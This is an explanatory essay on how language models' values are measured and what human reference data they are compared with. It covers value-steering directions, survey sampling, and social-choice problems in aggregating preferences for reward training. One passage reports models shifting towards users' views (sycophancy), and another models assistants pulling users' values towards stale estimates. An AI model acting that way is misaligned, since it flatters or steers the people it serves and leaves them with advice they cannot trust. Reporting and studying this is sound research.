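Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict how much effort changing each of a model's values would take. They ranked four interventions from least to most effort: prompting the model, asking it to reason step by step, fine-tuning it (a limited round of further training), and returning to pre-training. For each value, they recommend the lowest-effort intervention that produces a shift about as large as the typical difference between two countries.

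Researchers tried to change the value scores of two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. One prompt raised Qwen's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for tradition was much harder to change, and for Qwen, no intervention short of pre-training moved it far enough.

On a separate data set, the method's recommendation was right in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and value. But a prompt was the weakest intervention that was enough in 17 of the 20, so always recommending a prompt would have done better. All 12 of the method's prompt recommendations were right, but it recommended something stronger in five other cases where a prompt would have been enough. A one-sentence instruction can therefore change most of the values that these small models express, which makes it harder to say which values are a model's own.

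### Looking for the ring inside a model

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of questionnaires by comparing a model's internal directions for different values. They find each direction from the difference between the model's activity when it expresses a value and when it doesn't. If the directions reflect how people relate values, those for neighbouring values should be similar and those for conflicting values should differ.

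The evidence so far is mixed. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that values in the same broad group had similar directions, but so did some conflicting values, including security and self-direction. The paper concludes that models do not replicate the human value system. The directions may all have something in common, such as a tendency to talk about what matters in life, which would make even opposite values look alike. Similarly, people who rate everything highly make all values seem positively correlated.

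In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer, and used them to find directions for 20 values. The extra value is objectivity, which they place under universalism. They then removed what the directions had in common and compared the remaining similarities between them with those in a perfectly regular ring.

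On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the best method of finding directions gave a correlation of 0.51 with the ideal ring. A simpler method, which subtracts the average activity for one kind of answer from the average for the other, gave 0.46. In the post-trained version, the correlations fell to 0.33 and 0.24. Post-training seems to weaken the human-like arrangement, and people mostly use post-trained models.

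Larger models within a family generally came closer to the ring, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how close it came. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models that Abootorabi and colleagues tested, scored 0.38, below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

The result also depends on how researchers look for a direction. Some methods don't use the difference in activity and instead find the change that best makes the model choose the desired answers. These directions changed the chosen value about as well as the others, but their arrangement bore almost no resemblance to the ring. A direction can apparently make a model favour "tradition" in a test without capturing much of what tradition means.

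Abootorabi and colleagues pushed the model towards each value in turn and checked its choices on all the others. Directions that fitted the ring better had more human-like side effects, raising compatible values and lowering conflicting ones. This supports the idea that a human-like structure makes a model's behaviour easier to predict, at least when someone deliberately changes its values and tests it with multiple-choice questions. But the paper also describes 2025 work by Kang and colleagues, who mapped how changes in one value affected others inside models. Their maps differed from the human ones but still helped to steer models with fewer side effects. So an unfamiliar structure may be manageable if developers know what it is.

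Han and colleagues compared models with and without value prompts, separating the part of each direction that appears in both conditions from the part that appears in only one. The shared parts were arranged roughly like Schwartz's ring, but the parts specific to one condition were not. So the ring that appears when a model plays a character seems to draw on something that is also active when it answers normally.

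They describe a fit of 0.6 to 0.7 for the four broad groups of values as strong, but if they fitted only four points, shuffled labels would average a fit of about 0.5. The results for all ten values are more convincing because they clearly beat a random baseline.

Similarity of meaning could still explain much of this. Abootorabi and colleagues found the ring even after rewording all their questions and answers, so it doesn't depend on particular phrases. But "respect for custom" and "following the rules" are close in meaning however they are worded.

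### Why 0.8 and 0.37 are compatible

The score of about 0.8 measures whether the characters a model plays differ from one another as people do. It is like judging a novelist by the contrast between her miser and her saint, which shows how well she understands people but not how generous she is. The score of 0.37 measures whether the differences between the model's own rankings, made when it plays no character, follow human patterns. A model can easily do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

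In Rozen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 scored 0.77 with value prompts and 0.08 with the plain question, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Both scores used the same questionnaire and compared GPT-4 with the same people. A change of prompt can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between 0.8 and 0.37. The size of that gap has no precise meaning, because the two studies used different scales. Squaring 0.37 to put it on Yehudai and colleagues' scale gives about 0.14, but the studies also differ in their questions, models and human samples.

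How a model ranks values when it answers as itself is the relevant measure for deciding what values an assistant ought to have. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to give up a job to care for a parent usually gets an answer from the assistant as its developer released it, not from a random member of a simulated population. The high scores models get when playing characters are useful to social scientists, and they suggest that a model could adapt well to users who explain what they care about, but they are not evidence that the assistant's own priorities are human-like.

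A consistent assistant has hardly any value structure of its own for these methods to detect, so its average priorities are more informative. However, current measurements of those priorities are less reliable. Zheng and colleagues' sorts and Zhang and colleagues' survey scores both suggest that the priorities differ from people's, but conflict with other research on how they differ. A developer would need to know which values differ, and in which direction, before deciding whether the difference is a fault. For example, many users would want an assistant to keep giving power less weight than most people do.

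## Whose values the human reference data record

Whether a model gives power less weight than "most people" do depends on whose answers represent most people. Researchers have so far relied mainly on three data sets for these comparisons. Rozen and colleagues used the answers that Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) gathered, Zhang and colleagues used wave 7 of the World Values Survey, and Zheng and colleagues recruited 35 people.

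### Who answered

Schwartz and Cieciuch used data that researchers had collected for their own studies, not a sample drawn from the whole world. These researchers got the questionnaire from Schwartz and agreed to send him a copy of their data. They recruited people between 2017 and 2020, and most of the groups were convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to reach.

About three quarters of the 53,472 participants were in Europe, Russia, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which together have roughly a seventh of the world's population. There were 1,229 participants in Iceland, 1,201 in China and 963 in India. Ghana and South Africa were the only sub-Saharan African countries included, and there were no participants in Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh or Mexico.

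Average age also varied widely between groups. It was 34 overall, but under 25 in 19 of the 49 groups. The Vietnamese participants averaged 20.3, with a standard deviation of 1.3 years, so they were probably students, while the British averaged 45. A difference between Vietnam and Britain in these data may therefore be a difference between students and middle-aged people. Women made up 59 per cent of participants overall, but 42 per cent in India and 81 per cent in Portugal.

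The questionnaire came in 32 languages, and Schwartz checked each translation against a version translated back into English. But the Indian participants answered in Hindi and the Ghanaians in English, so an Indian who read only Tamil could not have taken part.

The World Values Survey is a much better sample of each country it covers. It aims for a representative sample of adults, usually those aged 18 and over, and a scientific committee must approve each country's plan before fieldwork begins. *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a page from the German data archive GESIS, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for wave 7. But according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, India's 2023 data were added only in the final update in April 2024, so analyses of earlier releases left out the world's most populous country.

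Zheng and colleagues aimed instead to find distinct outlooks, and their sorting method can do this with a few dozen deliberately chosen people. Leaving out any one participant barely changed the three outlooks they found. That is good evidence that the outlooks are stable within this sample, but it doesn't show how common they are in the world. Only five people's sorts define the outlook called liberty and accountability.

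| | Schwartz and Cieciuch | World Values Survey, wave 7 | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53,472 | 97,220 | 35 |
| Where | 49 cultural groups | 66 countries and territories | 22 countries of residence |
| Recruitment | Mostly convenience samples from separate studies | Representative samples of adults | People chosen to reveal different outlooks |
| Task | Rate 57 portraits | Answer a long general survey | Sort 140 moral statements, in English |

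### The raters behind post-training

Preference training uses the judgements of another group, the people a developer pays to compare a model's answers. They are a representative sample of a population only if the developer recruits them to be one.

Raters usually have influence in proportion to how much they work, whereas survey respondents each fill in the questionnaire once. If one rater compares 10,000 pairs of answers and 90 others compare 100 pairs each, the first rater has more influence than the other 90 together, unless the developer corrects for this.

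Either unrepresentative raters or the instructions they received could explain the social and political lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's models. To tell which, outsiders would need to know at least the raters' number, language, average age and share of women, as Schwartz and Cieciuch report for each of their groups. Critics can find the gaps in the survey data because the researchers described their samples. A developer who replaced its raters' judgements with a survey average would still rely on an unrepresentative group, but outsiders could check who was in it.

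### Who counts

Better sampling would fix only some of these faults. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants an AI to follow society's views must decide whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Even a public vote on these questions would require an earlier decision about who can vote. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

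Children are the largest group of living people that adult surveys leave out. About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Young children can't make considered judgements about how a machine should behave, but this is a weaker reason to exclude teenagers. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* notes that Schwartz's revised questionnaire is suitable from the age of 11. Parents can speak for their children's interests, but not always for their values. Baum points out that younger people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so excluding young people may shift the result.

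*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a post on an online forum, describes a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot's designers would learn something about people like the parents from a survey of adults, but probably little about the other three.

People not yet born could vastly outnumber everyone alive, and nobody can interview them. Baum considers a self-driving car that learns to drive from its passengers. Passengers may like to go fast, but the people who will live with the pollution would be better off if the car saved energy. In one study he cites, a car's programming changed its energy efficiency by 13 per cent, which adds up over a worldwide fleet. A car that learned only from living people would protect later generations only as much as living people wanted it to.

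Animals have the same problem. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and a robot that learned its values only from farmers might continue practices that cause great suffering. Researchers could observe cows or scan their brains, but they would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer a cow's "values" from the results. A proxy could instead answer for animals or future people, but designers would have to choose the proxy. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, protecting nature typically ranks twelfth of the 19 values. That ranking measures how much people care about nature, not how much nature or animals ought to matter.

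Surveys also miss many living adults, such as prisoners, refugees and people in war zones. Other people are missing because they or their ancestors were killed, and even a perfect random sample of the living would not correct for that. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, observes that the genocide of Indigenous peoples leaves their values underrepresented in any count of society's views.

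### How surveys measure values

Once designers have decided who counts, they still have to find out what those people value, and different methods can give very different answers. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people care about a gain or loss if it lies in the future. The estimated annual discount rate ranged from −6 per cent, meaning later gains matter more, to infinity, meaning the future doesn't matter at all. Some of this variation came from what the studies asked about, but much of it seems to come from the methods they used.

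He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that follows what she says about how people should drive will save energy, while one that copies her driving will speed. Either could be taken as her true view. The three data sets described above rely on what people report about themselves or their principles, so they would record her concern for nature but not how she drives.

Even identical answers may not mean the same thing everywhere. If a sentence about wanting to be successful sounds more boastful in one language than in another, two people who care equally about success would rate it differently. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested whether equal ratings indicated equal importance across their 49 groups, a property called scalar invariance. It did not hold for any of the four broad categories of values, and they warn that presenting the averages as norms would be misleading. This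 weakens the case for using the averages as Hadar-Shoval and colleagues did, to judge whether chatbots give the right weight to power or universalism. Comparing the order of a group's priorities, or the correlations between its values, is safer because the questions seem to measure broadly the same values in each group.

#### Answers shaped by circumstances

A survey records what people value in the circumstances they live in. A woman who has never been allowed to choose her job or her husband may give independence a low rating, and the questionnaire can't distinguish her from a woman who had both choices and still cares little about it. Baum mentions a related case from earlier work, in which poor people have adapted to poverty by wanting less. An AI that used their modest wishes as the standard for how to treat them would help keep them poor.

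Ratto and colleagues think that developers should consider the positions people speak from, including their power and expertise, and not only how many people hold each view. They suggest giving more weight to some groups for reasons of equity and showing users which populations contributed to an answer. The worry behind this proposal is serious, but a developer who decided that poor women's answers were distorted, and replaced them with what it thought they would say in better conditions, would take influence from people who already have very little. It would be better to count their answers without treating low demands as evidence of low needs.

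#### Answers that go out of date

Values also change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, draw on research in which scarcity during people's formative years favours conformity and security, while stability leaves more room for independence. They model a population in which everyone has an AI assistant that keeps an estimate of its user's values. If $V(t)$ is what the user values at step $t$ and $M(t)$ is the assistant's estimate, then

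$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t)$$

where $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant learns. If the user's values move steadily by an amount $v$ at each step, the estimate ends up trailing them by $v/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it is ten steps behind. A survey target that the developer never updates is like an assistant with $\lambda = 0$, and the gap keeps growing. The data from Schwartz and Cieciuch were already at least six years old by late 2026.

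The assistant in this model also pulls the user back towards its estimate, by $\alpha(M(t)-V(t))$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of its influence. An out-of-date estimate can therefore slow the change it failed to follow. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. Their model assumes this pull rather than measuring it, but they cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. If that happens widely, future surveys will partly record the influence of AI, and a developer that trains on them will copy some opinions that its own product spread.

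### How to combine them

Suppose the average score for tradition on a six-point scale is 4.8 in a country of 1.4 billion people and 3.0 in a country of 5 million. The combined average depends on whether each country or each person gets equal weight.

| What counts equally | Further assumption | Average for tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Each country | None | 3.90 |
| Each person | None | 4.79 |
| Each respondent | 1,000 in the large country, 2,000 in the small one | 3.60 |
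| Each user of the chatbot | 10 million in the large country, 4 million in the small one | 4.29 |

All four calculations are correct, and no further data would show which to use. Counting people treats individuals equally, but the small country almost disappears from the result. Counting countries protects small cultures, but it gives each citizen of the small country 280 times the weight of a citizen of the large one. Counting users focuses on the people the chatbot affects most directly, but whose values count then depends on a company's marketing. Researchers count respondents equally when they pool the answers without choosing weights, and it is hard to think of a moral argument for this when the sample sizes are arbitrary.

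Schwartz and Cieciuch gave their 49 groups equal weight when they drew the pooled ring of values. Their typical scores are also medians of the groups' averages, and the human scores that Rozen and colleagues list for caring and dominance match these medians. So the 226 Romanians count as much as the 6,867 Americans, which gives each Romanian about 30 times the weight of an American. The results also depend on how people are divided into groups. Russia makes up three groups, Switzerland, Canada and Israel two each, and the United States one. Baum compares this to elections, where redrawing the districts can change the winner even if nobody changes their vote, though nobody seems to have drawn these groups to get a particular result.

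The World Values Survey sets a sample size of 1,200 for any country with more than two million people. At that size, each respondent represents more than a million people in a country of 1.4 billion, but only about 4,000 in a country of 5 million. The share of "Curious Idealists" that Zhang and colleagues found among respondents would therefore apply to all adults in the surveyed countries only if the calculation weighted each country by its population. Zheng and colleagues instead give the three outlooks in their reference equal weight, although 22 people define one and five define another.

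Averages aren't the only way to combine views, but the main alternative has its own trouble. Suppose three people rank three values.

| | Most important | Next | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Tradition | Security | Independence |
| Boris | Security | Independence | Tradition |
| Chen | Independence | Tradition | Security |

Two of the three put tradition above security, two put security above independence, and two put independence above tradition, so the group's preferences form a cycle and no value comes first. Baum discusses this paradox, which Condorcet described in 1785, and notes that designers can escape it by asking how strongly each person feels. But they then need to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and the survey ratings are not comparable enough across countries to do that safely. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade for anything.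 If one person thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, any average misrepresents at least one of them.

### Does matching the structure avoid the question?

These problems would matter less if a developer copied only the structure of values and that structure were the same everywhere. There is good evidence that it partly is. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's pooled data, the 19 values appeared around the ring in exactly the order the theory predicts.

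The individual groups fit less evenly. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group's map with the pooled one using a coefficient that equals 1 when the patterns are the same. Scores above 0.90 count as similar, and scores below 0.85 do not. On the axis that separates concern for oneself from concern for others and for social order, all 49 groups counted as similar. On the axis that separates growth from self-protection, 40 did, but Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85. Groups in more developed countries tended to fit better on this axis. The correlation between fit and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, was 0.48.

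So Ghanaians would do badly if the test of having human values were closeness to the pooled ring. Measurement may explain some of this, since the Ghanaian participants were 400 people in their early twenties answering in English, and the questionnaire measured only 12 of the 19 values reliably in the Philippines. But a larger study, *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018), found a similar pattern with three different questionnaires. It calculated the correlations between the four broad groups of values within each of 376 samples, which covered 466,047 people in 104 countries.

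| Pair | Position on the ring | Average correlation | Range across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change, conservation | Opposite | −0.73 | −0.86 to −0.45 |
| Self-transcendence, self-enhancement | Opposite | −0.56 | −0.76 to −0.26 |
| Openness to change, self-transcendence | Neighbours | −0.41 | −0.72 to 0.08 for this pair and the next |
| Conservation, self-enhancement | Neighbours | −0.41 | As above |
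| Openness to change, self-enhancement | Neighbours | 0.09 | −0.36 to 0.60 |
| Conservation, self-transcendence | Neighbours | 0.08 | −0.45 to 0.55 |

Because of centring, the order of these correlations matters more than their signs. The pairs stayed in a similar order when Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centring.

The links between people's values vary widely from country to country. In most countries, people who prize independence and novelty also tend to put more weight on their own success and less on the welfare of others. This pattern is stronger in poorer countries, where values fall mainly along a single axis from self and freedom to other people and order. In richer countries, these values are more independent of one another. National income alone explained up to 40 per cent of the differences between countries in these correlations, compared with at most 13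 per cent for schooling and less than 9 per cent for income inequality.

Rudnev and colleagues also describe earlier research that sorted Europeans into five types by their values. About a fifth of people belonged to a type that highly valued both openness to change and self-transcendence, but in some of the less developed countries no respondent belonged to it. A model that played adventurous characters who cared deeply about strangers would seem ordinary in some countries and very odd in others.

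A model's structural similarity score can depend on which country it is compared with. Suppose the invented survey of four broad groups of values, which we used earlier to explain the calculation, came from a rich country. Both pairs of opposites have a correlation of −0.7, and the neighbours have correlations of −0.2 or −0.1. In an invented poorer country, the opposites also have a correlation of −0.7. But openness to change has a correlation of −0.6 with self-transcendence and 0.3 with self-enhancement, while conservation has a correlation of 0.3 with self-transcendence and −0.6 with self-enhancement. All these correlations are within the ranges that Rudnev and colleagues found. When we correlate the entries of the invented model's matrix with those of each country's matrix, the model scores 0.57 against the rich country and −0.19 against the poorer one. A developer who used the poorer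 country would therefore try to train the same model's structure in a different direction.

The structure may also change over time, though the evidence is less clear. In the European Social Survey, a regular poll in many European countries, the average correlation between openness to change and self-transcendence went from −0.32 in 2002 to −0.42 in 2012. But the number of countries in the analysis also rose from 20 to 29, so the added countries may explain the difference, rather than a change in people's values.

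The conflict between opposing values does seem close to universal. The two values in each opposing pair were negatively correlated in all 376 samples, and national income made no clear difference to these correlations once Rudnev and colleagues took schooling into account. Some broad priorities are also widely shared. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, benevolence, self-direction and concern for other people's welfare typically rank near the top, and tradition and power rank at the bottom.

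A developer could build a target from the two oppositions alone without favouring any country much. A model would meet this target easily, since it would only have to treat independence as conflicting with obedience, and personal success as conflicting with concern for others. For a more detailed target, such as one that includes whether people who love adventure also tend to care about strangers, the developer would again have to choose whose answers to use.

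## What a population average leaves out

Suppose a research institute surveyed every person on Earth, and everyone answered honestly and used the rating scale in the same way. A developer could then calculate humanity's average value profile and value-correlation matrix exactly. Both would still be poor standards for an AI's values, because even an exact average might not match any one person's values.

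### An average that nobody holds

If half of a population rates tradition 1 on the six-point scale and the other half rates it 6, the average is 3.5, which nobody chose and the questionnaire doesn't offer. Real populations are less neatly divided, but Neuman warns that one moderate answer can hide several clusters of incompatible values. Zhang and colleagues describe five human types, each with an average profile that differs from the overall average.

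If half the people in a survey answer 1 and half answer 6, the average is 3.5. Whether that is a better compromise than 1 or 6 depends on how we measure its distance from people's answers. The average distance is 2.5 points from 3.5, but it is also 2.5 points from 1, from 6 and from anything in between. The middle is closest only if we square the distances, which makes one large miss count for more than two half its size. It is reasonable to weigh people's disappointment that way, but this is a moral judgement that the survey results don't establish. The median doesn't avoid the problem, because if 51 people in 100 answer 6, the median is 6 whatever the other 49 answer.

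People sometimes want a compromise. Two friends who like a room at 18 and 24 degrees can probably live with 21. But a patient might ask whether to refuse a blood transfusion because her religion forbids it. If half the population thinks her religion settles the matter and half thinks it is irrelevant, advice that gives it moderate weight is wrong according to both halves.

Averaging can also give minorities less influence than their numbers suggest. The Moral Machine, an online platform, asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used more than 18 million of these choices, made by 1.3 million people, to model their combined preferences. The method estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature of a dilemma and averages the weights. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari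 and Lipton (2023) analysed this kind of averaging for a population of two groups, in which everyone in a group has the same weights. They found that when the groups disagree, the minority prevails in a smaller share of cases than its share of the population.

| Share of choices on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
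| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

The more the groups disagree, the more their weights cancel out, and what remains mostly reflects the majority. The minority fares even worse if both groups exaggerate to pull the average towards themselves. If their exaggeration settles into a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

### A correlation that is true of no group

An average correlation can mislead in a different way. Six people rate achievement and benevolence.

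| | Achievement | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Three villagers | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Three city dwellers | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

(To keep the example simple, everyone's average across the whole questionnaire is the same, so centring changes nothing.)

The villager who cares most about achievement also cares most about benevolence, and so does the city dweller who cares most about achievement. The correlation within each group is +1. To pool all six people, we measure every score from the overall average of 3.5, multiply each person's two differences and add up the products. The villagers contribute −1.25, −2.25 and −1.25, and so do the city dwellers. The squared differences for each value add up to 17.5, so

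$$r = \frac{-9.5}{17.5} \approx -0.54$$

The −9.5 is the sum of +4 from differences between people in the same group and −13.5 from the gap between the village and the city. So the pooled correlation mostly reflects the difference between villagers and city dwellers.

A model matched to the population average would treat ambition and kindness as conflicting values. If a villager mentioned that she had become more ambitious, the model would predict that she cared less about her neighbours, even though the ambitious people in her village are the kind ones. That prediction would seem just as odd to a city dweller.

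Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that it is more common than people think, especially when researchers draw conclusions about subgroups or individuals from data on whole populations. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, similarly criticize research on Schwartz's theory. They think a culture's average member is a poor guide to which values are compatible for the individuals in it, and they propose instead counting how often particular priorities occur.

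A developer could calculate the correlation within each group and average the results. That works here, but if the correlation were +1 in one group and −1 in the other, the average would be 0, which again describes neither group. The developer would also have to know which groups matter.

Rudnev and colleagues found the two main oppositions of Schwartz's ring in every sample, so the paradox doesn't affect them. It can affect finer details, such as the link between conservation and self-transcendence, where the average correlation was near zero but the correlation was clearly positive in some samples and clearly negative in others.

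### A majority that contradicts itself

A developer who distrusts averages might count majorities instead, but majorities can conflict with each other. Suppose that of Amina, Boris and Chen, two put tradition above security, two put security above independence, and two put independence above tradition. Whichever value the model puts first, two of the three would prefer a particular other value there. Averaging their ranks makes all three values equal, the same result as if nobody had a preference.

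The same problem arises in preference training. Developers usually train a reward model, a program that gives higher scores to the answers people preferred, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

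Scores lie on a line, so they can't form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when people's preferences do form one, the result depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose our three people compare an answer based on tradition with one based on security, and the security answer with one based on independence, but nobody asks them to compare tradition with independence. Tradition beats security and security beats independence, each by two to one. The reward model then predicts that 80 per cent of people prefer the tradition answer to the independence answer, when only one of the three does.

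The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings, and the collective ranking never contains a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
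- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies the theorem to training on human feedback. He concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI democratically, and that any system trained this way will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". He wants developers to publish their voting rules and to build models for particular groups of users.

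Publishing the rules is a good idea, but Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every rule treats people unequally. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude only that we have to give up the independence condition. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), standard reward training already violates that condition, because the ranking of two answers depends on the other comparisons in the data. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) call it naive to infer from such theorems that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. They argue that which conditions matter depends on the decision.

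The theorem also assumes that we know only how people rank the options. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) notes that rules without a dictator become possible with more information, such as comparable measures of how strongly people feel. Averaging ratings is one such rule, so it never produces a cycle, but survey ratings are not comparable enough across countries to rely on it.

Mishra's claim about every user rests on another theorem, in which the economist Amartya Sen showed that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide a private matter. Mishra illustrates it with two raters judging statements about a political party, but his example contains no conflict, since one ranking satisfies both raters' private claims and every preference they share. In Sen's own example, which does contain a conflict, a prude most wants nobody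 to read a racy novel, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides for himself, the neighbour reads it, although both would prefer that the prude read it.

The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. Similarly, a developer who lets users choose how their own chatbot talks may have to ignore their wishes about other people's chatbots, but that seems a small loss.

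### One system, many answers

Matching the whole distribution of values would describe the population without these faults. Half of the model's runs would give tradition a rating of 1 and half a rating of 6, and the runs would reproduce the separate correlations found among villagers and among city dwellers. But a developer releases one system, and a user who asks it a question gets one answer, not the whole distribution.

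Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80 per cent of people choose answer A, and in the other 20 per cent do. Here are three ways a model could match the overall figure of 50 per cent.

| What the model does | How often the first group gets A | How often the second group gets A | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows each group's opinion | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Gives everyone the same odds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
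| Reverses the groups, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example | 20% | 80% | 50% |

A perfect overall match therefore leaves open who hears what.

Distributional matching, taken literally, means answering at random, in proportion to how many people hold each view. On a question that divides people 80 to 20, people in the minority would hear their own view in 20 per cent of conversations, whereas a model that always sided with the majority would never give it to them. The majority would hear its view 80 per cent of the time. This is better for the minority but pleases fewer people overall, since 68 per cent of answers would agree with the user, compared with 80 per cent for the model that always sides with the majority. Feffer and colleagues discuss a similar method, randomised dictatorship, which follows the wishes of one person picked at random. Its advantage is that nobody gains by exaggerating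 their preferences.

When a model samples its answers at random to match the spread of views in a population, it harms the people who get the rarer answer. A woman deciding between a better job and her ageing parents might get advice that four in five people would reject, without being told that it is unusual. If she asked again, she might get the opposite advice. Random variety makes more sense in creative work, where it stops a model from recycling a few popular responses, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

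Presenting several views would serve her better. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules that elect several winners, and listing the winners as typical answers. The choice of rule can determine whether a minority view is listed. Suppose 70 per cent of people approve of three versions of one view and 30 per cent approve only of a different view. If the model lists the three answers with the most approval, all three come from the majority. A proportional rule would give one place to the minority. Even then, some views will be too rare to make a short list, and a list is no use when the model has to act, such as when a moderation system must either delete a photograph or keep it.

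**Adapting to the user** is the best of the three for people with unusual values, as long as they can say what those values are. If the model guesses from their age or nationality instead, it will misjudge anyone who disagrees with their group, which is one person in five in Wu and Bodhwani's example.

A model that adapts accurately to its users can still end up flattering them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, observe that a model that tells all users what they already think will reproduce the population's spread of opinion without challenging anyone. In a small test on contested values, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, shifted towards users' views and did poorly at changing position only for good reasons. The researchers want a model to point out that reasonable people disagree, and to change its position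 when a user gives a new argument but not when the user merely insists.

Adapting to the user also ignores everyone else. A father who asks how to discipline his son would get advice that suits him, but not necessarily his son. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that a developer can personalise from judgments that must affect all users. Conitzer and colleagues also consider separate systems for separate groups, which have the same limit. Diners who disagree can go to different restaurants, but a national government may need one system for all its citizens.

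### Some rules are fairer than others

When a decision binds everybody, someone has to combine conflicting views. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train on feedback from many people already do this, often without having chosen a rule. They illustrate how much the rule matters with an example of 23 voters and three options, which here are values.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
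|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tradition | Security | Independence |
| 4 | Tradition | Independence | Security |
| 9 | Security | Independence | Tradition |
| 4 | Independence | Tradition | Security |
| 2 | Independence | Security | Tradition |

The majorities form a cycle again. Conitzer and colleagues compare the first three rules below, and Halpern and colleagues discuss the fourth.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
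|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | Independence |
| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | Tradition |
| Ranked pairs | Breaks the cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority | Security |
| Maximal lottery | Draws at random, with odds that no other choice beats on average | Security 64%, tradition 27%, independence 9% |

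Every value wins under some rule, although no voter has changed their mind.

Halpern and colleagues explain that standard reward training, under ideal conditions, ranks answers by Borda count. This method favours answers many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. That tendency is sensible in an assistant, though critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards bland answers.

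A worse problem is that adding a near-copy of an answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 60 per cent of people think the woman with ageing parents should stay near them and 40 per cent think she should take the job, so "stay" wins. The developer then adds a clumsier wording of "take the job", which everyone ranks just below the original. "Stay" still gets 60 per cent against each of the others, so it averages 60 per cent. But "take the job" gets 40 per cent against "stay" and 100 per cent against its copy, so it averages 70 per cent and wins.

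Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. In this example that would put "stay" back on top, because it wins both of its comparisons. So a step that looks like tidying the data can decide which advice the woman hears. Another remedy gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but then somebody must define what counts as a near-copy.

A reward model can even score one answer above another that every rater preferred. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves this for models that add up weighted features of an answer, according to Halpern and colleagues. A single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the most common or influential kinds can mean getting a unanimous one wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the failure can persist in some more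 flexible models, including simple neural networks of limited size. These proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so we can't infer from them how often this happens in practice.

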